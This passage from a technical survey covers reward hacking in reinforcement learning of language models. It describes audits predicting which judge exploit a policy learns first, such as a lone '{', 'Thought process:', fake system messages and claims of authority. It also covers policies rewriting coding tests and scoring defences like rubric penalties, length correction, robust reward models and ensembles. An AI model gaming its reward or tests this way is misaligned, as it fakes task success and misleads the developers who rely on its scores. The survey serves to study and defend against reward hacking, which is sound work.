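3. Measure how often the starting policy produces each pattern. They sampled 16 answers to each of 250 problems and counted the patterns with rule-based detectors, which ignore any response that contains real mathematical work.
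4. Multiply the two rates by the number of responses in a training step. The result, called exposure, is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training.
5. Record the pattern with the highest exposure as the prediction.

Suppose each training step has 256 responses (32 prompts with eight answers each). In 2% of them, the policy merely asserts that its advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts this 60% of the time. In another 0.5%, the policy gives a sham explanation, which the judge accepts 90% of the time. The exposure, or expected number of accepted responses per step, is about 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 for the assertion and 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 for the sham explanation. We would therefore expect the policy to exploit the assertion first, even though the judge accepts the sham explanation more often when it sees one.

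Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. Lyu and colleagues fitted the formula ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x to their main experiment, where x is the exposure and t is the step at which exploitation begins. For an exposure of 3.1, the formula puts that at about step 90. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time, as one would expect if exploitation takes off after about the same number of rewarded exploits each time. In practice that number varied between 234 and 804.

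### Thirty-six training runs

To test the audit, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, but only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses contained one of the patterns.

They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these frequencies across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each frequency once. This made a pattern's frequency independent of how readily the judges accepted it. Each run lasted 300 steps, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward and no KL penalty. Three of the 36 runs used a policy without planted patterns.

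In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in 2. In 5 runs it ranked highest on neither measure.

The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure at the easier task of predicting which patterns a policy will exploit at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than guessing. Many patterns fool almost no judge, so the false-positive rate is enough to rule them out. Exposure helps mainly in picking the winner from several patterns that the judge often accepts.

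The experiment also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle, because it included both of their judges. The tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the untuned one on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the tuned judge in all three runs and the untuned judge in one of three. That one run was the only run with the untuned judge in which a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in the main experiment. The runs started from the same policies with both judges, so the difference came from how often each judge accepted the strings.

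Planted strings made up a large share of the fine-tuning examples in the main experiment, about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the frequency pointed to the other. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

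| Judge | Pattern | Share of policy's responses | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Sham explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
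| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Sham explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. Exploitation began within the predicted range of steps each time, but the ranges were wide (44 to 153 for the first pair in the table), and it always began before the formula's central estimate.

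Four further runs simulated a patch by automatically rejecting one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would settle on next in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. When the researchers blocked the pattern the policy had originally settled on, it switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Developers would therefore need to repeat the audit after each repair until no pattern on the list has a high exposure.

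### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 outbreaks happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times, led to exploitation, even with exposures as high as 9.4.

The likely reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which grades each answer relative to others for the same prompt. It samples a group of eight answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

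√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

On a hard prompt, an exploit may be the only one of eight answers the judge accepts, which gives q = 1/8 and an advantage of 2.47. On an easy prompt where the judge accepts six of the eight, q = 3/4 and the advantage is 0.54. The exploit earns the same reward in both groups, but training reinforces it 4.6 times as strongly on the hard prompt. In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones, and the ratio of advantages was about 2.6.

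Rejected answers also affect training, with an advantage of −0.35 when q = 1/8 and −1.62 when q = 3/4. An exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of 0.6 × 2.47 − 0.4 × 0.35 = 1.34 in groups like the hard one (q = 1/8), so training makes it more common. In groups like the easy one (q = 3/4), the average is −0.32, so training makes it rarer. An exploit becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers.

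Lyu and colleagues' refined score accounts for this by replacing the false-positive rate (FPR) with (FPR − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)), where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The refined score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time. There is little reason not to use it, since it only requires the judge to grade a sample of the policy's ordinary answers as well. However, it did no better than plain exposure in the four patched runs. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which may have contributed to the contrast between them.

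Models that have finished training show a similar tendency. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with built-in ways to cheat, at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the game got harder.

But easy prompts can also lead to reward hacking. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under a set of constraints and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every constraint to earn the main reward, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of its responses by step 38. When it had to satisfy only the easiest constraint, which it always did, "silver" reached that level in 47 steps. It took 77 steps with seven constraints and partial credit, which made steady improvement possible.

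The two experiments are compatible because Lyu and colleagues' "easy" problems still left the policy room to improve, much like Prime Intellect's seven constraints. The exploits also differ, since a lone "{" replaces the answer and can earn no more than a correct answer would, while "silver" can be added to a good answer to earn extra. Once every answer in a group satisfies the constraints, only the bonus for "silver" distinguishes them, so training has nothing else to reinforce. Very easy prompts are therefore probably risky when an exploit, such as flattery or extra length, can be added to a good answer.

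### Where the audit falls short

The runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The audit would have predicted this, since the patterns' exposure was below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all of them. But without planting, Huang and colleagues' larger policy found "{" at around iteration 450, and Zhao and colleagues' policy found "Thought process:", so low exposure may only mean that exploitation will take longer. The choice of model may matter too. Lyu and colleagues' only policy was a Qwen model, and EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

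The cutoff of 1.92 doesn't carry over to other settings. Prime Intellect also rewarded a model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The word originally appeared in 0.16% of responses, which is an exposure of about 0.2 with 128 responses per step, yet by step 100 it appeared in 47.7%. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in Lyu and colleagues' runs, which probably explains much of the difference. Developers can use exposure to rank patterns, but they would need trial runs with their own settings to know what level is dangerous.

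*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that starting frequency matters. The researchers rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that began with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, while one that began at 0.5% never did. But when the researchers gave partial credit for getting close, models could learn behaviours they had almost never produced before. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment gave either full credit or none. A reward model or rubric can give partial credit, which could lead a policy step by step to an exploit whose measured frequency was zero.

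Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that was not exploited first had the higher false-positive rate. In three of those four, it overtook the first exploit 10 to 130 steps after the first outbreak. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the judge must accept an answer even more often for it to stand out. The false-positive rate then predicts the next exploit better than exposure does, provided that the policy still produces the pattern at all. It therefore makes sense to repair the patterns with the highest false-positive rates as well as those with the highest exposure.

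The audit's most serious gap is that it covers only patterns on the list. Newer judges can have very specific weaknesses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other strings. Larger policies may well find tricks outside the 14 families. When answers can be checked for correctness, developers could partly close this gap by collecting every wrong answer the judge accepts from the starting policy and looking for new patterns. Nobody has yet tested this audit on open-ended answers, where a flaw may be a matter of tone or emphasis. The related experiments on such answers use judges with deliberately injected biases.

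### Other early indicators

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when exploitation will become dominant, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the scorer. They studied coding problems with two known loopholes, one of which let the policy pass without solving the problem by writing its own test function. A higher initial rate of exploitation did not reliably mean that exploitation would become dominant sooner. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that frequency alone is a poor guide.

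The simulator records, for each prompt, the probability that the policy will answer correctly, exploit the loophole or do neither. It repeatedly samples a batch of simulated responses and updates the probabilities for all prompts. It learned the update rule from ten real training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For eight unseen recipes for training a 4-billion-parameter model, its predictions of the typical takeover step were off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, presumably because the timing varies so much between runs.

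The simulations can help developers choose the order of prompts. Orderings that Deng and colleagues selected this way delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings, and the policy also solved slightly more problems honestly. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make the takeover happen earlier, possibly because it groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits. Sampling more answers per prompt could also make it happen earlier. But the simulator requires earlier runs on the same pool of prompts and a reliable detector for the exploit, whereas Lyu and colleagues' audit requires no reinforcement learning runs.

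EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to turn up in ordinary samples. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to exploit coding tests, then gave the opening words of the copy's reasoning to the original model and recorded how often the original went on to exploit the test. They corrected for how unlikely the original was to begin that way by itself. Early in training, the estimates were hundreds to 100,000 times too low, because the first exploits mostly looked accidental and involved no reasoning about cheating. The trend in the estimates was more useful, and within the first few checkpoints it perfectly separated the 6 cases in which exploitation later became common from the 10 in which it didn't. That was an easy test, though, since most of the 10 came from models trained on unrelated data, and all the training was by imitation.

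A low rate of visible exploitation partway through reinforcement learning can be falsely reassuring. Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding runs in which the policy first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving problems, and later rewrote the tests successfully.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, question the policy instead. At each checkpoint they show it a fixed solution and ask whether the solution is correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without being correct. The policy got better at judging correctness first, then at predicting whether a solution would pass, and then at explaining exploits, all before it began exploiting the tests regularly. Checkpoints that scored high on these questions but rarely exploited the tests tended to precede heavy exploitation.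 The method can't help developers choose a judge before training, but it could give them a reason to pause a run while most answers still don't exploit the tests.

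## Scoring rules that give known exploits less reward

Once developers know from an audit which bad answers a scorer overrates, they can replace the scorer or change how it turns an answer into a number. They can have it rate answers one at a time or in pairs, correct its scores for length, add penalties to a rubric, train a reward model to ignore wording, or combine several scorers. Each of these reduces the reward for some exploits but not for others.

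### One answer at a time or two side by side

A judge can rate each answer separately (absolute scoring) or choose the better of two (pairwise comparison). Seeing two answers together makes small differences easier to notice, including ones that shouldn't count. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often irrelevant features change the verdict under each method.

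In one experiment, four open-weight judges chose between pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts, including any mistakes. In pairwise comparison, the judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When they gave absolute scores from 1 to 7, the rewritten answer overtook the other only about 9% of the time. The three features had almost the same effect, and larger judges were not reliably better. In pairwise comparison, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters switched 37.8% of the time, and one with 3 billion switched 32.8% of the time.

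These rates measure how much verdicts changed, not how many were wrong, and some of the rewritten answers may have been clearer. A second experiment avoided this problem by using 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. When both answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them identical absolute scores 85 to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in pairwise comparison only 2 to 7% of the time, even though ties were allowed. When one answer broke one or two rules but sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while absolute scoring was about as accurate as before.

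Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of the samples that Tripathi and colleagues checked. When it ranked three answers at once, replacing one with a different answer reversed its ranking of the other two in 10.5% to 17% of cases, depending on the order of presentation. If a training reward is based on such a ranking, an answer's reward depends partly on which other answers are in the group.

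A bias toward assertive answers can reach a policy even if no judge compares answers during the policy's training. Developers often have a judge label pairs of answers, then train a reward model on the labels. The reward model scores one answer at a time, but it can still learn any preference for assertive answers in those labels.

Absolute scoring has drawbacks too. Different judges use the scale differently, and one judge may give the same score to answers of different quality. If every answer to a prompt scores 6 out of 7, a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. Absolute scoring also doesn't stop every exploit. The judges that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct maths answer were rating answers one at a time, and a judge choosing between that string and an actual solution would probably do better. Absolute scoring therefore looks like the better choice when the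 likely exploit is an appealing style added to a real answer. However, the evidence comes from four judges released in 2024, and Tripathi and colleagues did not train a policy with either method.

### Correcting for length

Models could once raise their win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, simply by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero and calculates what the preference would have been. In simplified form, the regression is

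P(judge prefers the model's answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + q + b × d)))

where m is the strength of the model, q is the effect of the instruction, d is the length difference and b is the judge's taste for length. Suppose that m + q is 0.2 and that the model's answers are long enough for b × d to be 0.9. The judge then prefers them 75% of the time. With d set to zero, the figure falls to 55%, so most of the apparent advantage came from length. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

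The regression can separate m from b × d only if the model's answers vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting the model for longer or shorter answers when the lengths vary too little. This matters especially for reward hacking because a policy that has learned to exploit a preference for length may write long answers to everything.

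Even when lengths vary, the correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length that the instructions asked for. The correction also removes credit for length that an answer needed, because the regression doesn't distinguish a useful example from padding. And it adjusts only for features that developers have included. They could add the number of headings or bullet points, but to correct for an assertive tone, they would first have to find a way to measure it.

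A corrected win rate is an average over many answers, which is enough for evaluation, but training needs a reward for each answer. The usual approach is to subtract a penalty for length from that reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this when training a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the penalty, the share of the policy's answers that reached a limit of about 4,000 characters fell from 42.9% to 0.2%, and the score on a sample of HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics, rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

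The penalty clearly stopped the policy from padding its answers, but the rise in score is less convincing because the test cut off answers at the length limit, which put long answers at a disadvantage. On the larger English-language version of HealthBench, with a much higher limit, the policy trained without the penalty scored 0.339.

### Rubrics with negative criteria

A rubric can name an exploit and subtract points for it. Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative for something the answer should not do, and a mark m, which is 1 if the judge finds that the answer fits the criterion and 0 if not. A common way to calculate the score is

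score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the prompt asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach. One answer gives good steps and an important warning but omits ventilation. Another gives the steps and merely states that it has covered every safety precaution, the trick that Shan and Shao describe. A lenient judge credits the second answer with meeting both safety criteria.

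| Criterion | Weight | Sound answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against mixing bleach with other cleaners | +5 | 1 | 1 (judge's mistake) |
| Gives the steps in a workable order | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends ventilation | +2 | 0 | 1 (judge's mistake) |
| Claims to have covered safety without naming a precaution | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score without the negative criterion** | | **0.8** | **1.0** |
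| **Score with the negative criterion** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The negative criterion makes the exploit lose even though the judge is still wrong about two of the positive ones. The penalty must be larger than the points gained by deceiving the judge. Here the exploit leads by 2 points, so a weight of −1 would leave it ahead. If the judge spots the exploit with probability p, the exploit scores 10 − 4p points on average, which is less than the sound answer's 8 only if p is above one half.

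Some developers raise any negative total to zero, which can hide further violations. An answer that earns 3 points and loses 8 for two violations gets the same reward as one that earns 3 and loses 4 for a single violation, so removing the second violation doesn't increase the reward. Allowing negative totals avoids this.

The formula also assumes that the judge marks each criterion separately. Liu and colleagues instead use implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. This needs only one verdict per answer, but the judge then decides how much each weight matters, and a penalty of −4 may have little effect on the rating. Separate marks also let developers see which criterion the policy is exploiting. With either method, a negative criterion penalises only an exploit that somebody listed in the rubric.

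### Training a reward model to ignore wording

Penalties and corrections leave the scorer unchanged. Developers who train their own reward model can also teach it to ignore certain changes to an answer when scoring it.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) first measured how badly existing reward models handle changes that should not affect which answer is better. They applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench's prompts and answers. Some follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to a subject, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct code and "# good" after every line of the incorrect code.

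All ten of the leading reward models the researchers tested lost accuracy, and some fell below chance. The classifier that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. In RewardBench's maths section, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so the models had apparently relied partly on the format to identify correct solutions.

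To train a more robust reward model, they took a dataset of answers with human scores and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer. They then minimised

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

where r is the reward model's score, y is the original answer, y′ is the paraphrase, s is the human score, and α, usually 10, sets how strongly the two scores must match. If people gave an answer 4 and the reward model gives the original 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.0, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 6.4. Training would therefore work mostly on closing the gap between the two versions.

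The table compares this model with one that had ordinary training. "Altered" is the average accuracy over all the transformations.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: altered | Robust: original | Robust: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

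The robust model does better on altered items in three of the four sections, but worse on the originals in all four. In Safety, it does worse on both versions, and its accuracy falls less when the items are altered only because it started lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that it does worse in Safety because the training data contained no safety examples. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human scores helped less than the matching term did.

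Training on paraphrases also made the model more robust to changes it hadn't seen in training. In Chat, the average loss from transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. This is the most useful finding here, because developers can't list every change a policy might make. Oddly, the model didn't become more robust to paraphrases themselves in Reasoning, where the loss rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

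The researchers then used both reward models for best-of-64 sampling and for fine-tuning a policy on the selected answers. Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, chose the robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases, so a check by people or an unrelated judge would be more persuasive.

### Letting the reward model find its own mistakes

Paraphrases are the same for every reward model, but each reward model has its own weaknesses. In REFORM, a method from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, the reward model's own scores guide a search for answers that it misjudges. The search works as follows:

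1. Select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. Earlier work suggests that these pairs influence training most.
2. For each pair, write a new good answer that scores badly. A policy trained on the human preferences proposes the five most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that gives the lowest reward, with some weight on fluency. Repeat until the answer is complete.
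3. Write a new bad answer that scores well in the same way, using a policy trained on reversed preferences and picking the tokens that give the highest reward.
4. Keep a new good answer only if it scores below the pair's original bad one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good one.
5. Add these cases to the training data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from scratch.

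In one example, the user asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave 0.73 to the original bad answer, which suggested cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. The search produced a rambling, misspelled refusal that scored −3.56, but REFORM treats the refusal as the better answer because it is harmless.

The new cases enlarged the training data by 10%, while RRM, an earlier method that recombines existing examples, makes it eight times as large. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on wordier answers and on answers with misspelled, repeated or capitalised harmful words. They report an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45% in the version published in 2026, though they noted slightly worse results for capitalisation in the 2025 version. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from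 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but 512 test pairs are too few to distinguish these drops from chance.

The reward model had to be trained from scratch. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the existing model on the new cases alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. A developer who patches a reward model using only examples of its latest exploit could have the same problem.

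REFORM is less helpful against reward hacking than its robustness figures suggest. Training pushes policies toward high scores, so the mistakes they exploit are mostly bad answers that the reward model overrates. REFORM's search was clearly better than random rewording or prompting a stronger model at finding good answers with low scores, but no better at finding bad answers with high scores. It found more of these bad answers when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

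The labels are also uncertain. Gemini and GPT-4 checked whether samples of the new answers were as harmful or harmless as intended, but no person confirmed that a garbled refusal is better than a readable answer with a bad prank in it. The researchers recommend another round of human labelling, which seems sensible before anyone trains on such pairs.

### Combining several scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, an exploit that fools one may not fool another. Developers can therefore score each answer with several reward models or judges, called an ensemble, and combine the results. The mean treats all the scores equally. The minimum takes the lowest. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

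reward = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. This λ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ for KL divergence. The table applies these rules and the median to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 8, 8, 7 | 7.67 | 8 | 7 | 7.56 |
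| Exploit that fools two scorers | 10, 10, 5 | 8.33 | 10 | 5 | 5.56 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The mean and the median both rank the exploit that fools two scorers above the sound answer, the median because it ignores the one low score. The minimum ranks the sound answer higher, as does the disagreement penalty for any λ above 0.125. No rule that uses only these scores can help against the last exploit, because all the scorers rate it as excellent.

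Taking the minimum also has a drawback, since a good answer gets a low reward if even one scorer wrongly rates it low. The scorers must also use the same scale. Ordinary reward models have no fixed zero point, so one that scores everything 10 points higher than the others would never supply the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

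Early evidence for ensembles was encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and supplied the labels, a quarter of which the researchers flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation, while taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. With the flipped labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over the average for a single reward model.

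Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and the policy improved much less.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human preference labels and pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, to compare reward models that shared their pretraining with ones that didn't. In best-of-64 summarisation with the largest size, policies using a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five built from different pretrained models raised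 it to 90%. The choice of rule for combining scores mattered little, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

Reinforcement learning still led to reward hacking in some of their runs, and more of it showed up when the evaluator was PaLM 2, which had not learned from the same preference data. The labels probably explain much of the difference from Coste and colleagues' results. Randomly flipped labels cause errors that vary between training runs, and an ensemble can remove these errors. Human labels also contain consistent tendencies, which every reward model trained on them can learn.

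### Ignoring answers that judges disagree about

*Judging the Judges* (Liu et al., October 2026) applies the idea to judges that use rubrics. Its method, RaRE, uses disagreement to decide which answers to ignore in training. Liu and colleagues first trained the same policy with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the choice of judge greatly affected the result.

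A policy trained on the mean of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings scored 0.307, which was worse than training with the better judge alone (0.338) and only slightly better than training with the other (0.296). The researchers then changed the reward for answers on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the range, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They replaced each such answer's reward with the average for the rest of its group. Under GRPO, this gives the answer an advantage of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. The change affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347.

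RaRE also gives less weight to judges whose ratings are uncertain. It uses the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible ratings to calculate the judge's mean rating and variance, then weights that mean by 1/(1 + variance). For example, if one judge assigns all its probability to a 4 and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4, the second has a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain mean of 3.5. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, this weighting alone gave 0.330, slightly worse than either judge alone. Adding the removal rule gave 0.364, the best result in the study.

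GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the scores could have favoured policies it had helped to train. When the researchers regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another developer, RaRE still came first. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

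The HealthBench gain may also be less reliable than it looks. The researchers chose the 30% threshold using 1,000 questions from the same benchmark, and the results changed erratically around it. The score on those questions was 0.314 with no answers removed, 0.273 with 2% removed, 0.330 with 5% removed and 0.301 with 9% removed. It is hard to see why removing 2% would lower the score so much when removing 5% raises it. Chance differences between training runs could easily explain part of the pattern, and the HealthBench confidence intervals don't account for them.

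The study measured the quality of the policy's answers, not how often it exploited its judges, so it gives only indirect evidence that RaRE defends against reward hacking. The rule is also milder than a disagreement penalty, because an exploit that fools only one judge earns an average reward, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. Training also ignores a dangerous answer that only one judge spots, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

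### Why scorers make the same mistakes

All of these rules depend on scorers disagreeing about exploits, but scorers often agree. Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that every member of their ensembles rewarded. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Rewarding factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

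Scorers may acquire the same mistakes because they start from the same pretrained model, which already represents some features of a text more prominently than others, or because they learn from the same preference data. In the summarisation data, for instance, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model learned this preference. Training then moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the data, where the reward models all extrapolate the same trend. They agree on these answers only because their training data contained no examples to the contrary, so their agreement should not be read as confidence.

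*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. As the ensemble grows, training on its mean approaches training on the gold reward if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, it approaches training on the biased reward instead, and adding members does not remove the bias.

Using judges from different developers should help, but probably less than one would hope. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The language models he tested matched the human labels in 70 to 74% of cases. Two judges that are each right 72% of the time would agree on only about 60% of cases if their errors were independent.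 To agree on 89%, they must both be wrong on about 22%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 80% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels, but the overlap is still large.

Developers can measure this overlap before training. The audit in the previous section gives each judge's false-positive rate for each known exploit, and developers can use the same data to calculate how often all the judges accept an exploit at once. Suppose three judges accept a sham explanation 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept it 12% of the time. If all three actually accept it 38% of the time, then the first two both accept it in 95% of the cases where the third does, and taking the minimum score gives hardly more protection than using the third judge alone. Replacing one of the first two with a judge that rejects the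 sham explanation would then make sense, since every extra scorer adds to the cost of training.

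## Deciding how far to optimise against a score

Some mistakes will remain however developers choose, correct or combine their scorers. In the three-answer example, harder optimisation made the same mistake more damaging, so developers need to decide when to stop optimising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that random errors in a reward model's scores needn't by themselves make answers worse. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of any gain in score is a gain in quality, however far optimisation goes. They suspect that quality falls mainly because of systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too highly, which grow worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

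### Measuring optimisation in nats

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by KL divergence. The formula for best-of-n, mentioned in the first section, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can see why by giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the policy's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n, the density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over winning answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n.

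Sampling 16 times as many answers, from n = 64 to n = 1,024, raises the KL divergence only from 3.2 to 5.9 nats (6.93 − 1.00).

The formula assumes that no two answers are the same. When answers repeat, it gives only an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows. In the three-answer example from the first section, the actual KL divergence of best-of-64 is 2.4 nats, and no value of n could raise it above 3.9.

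### How quality rises and then falls

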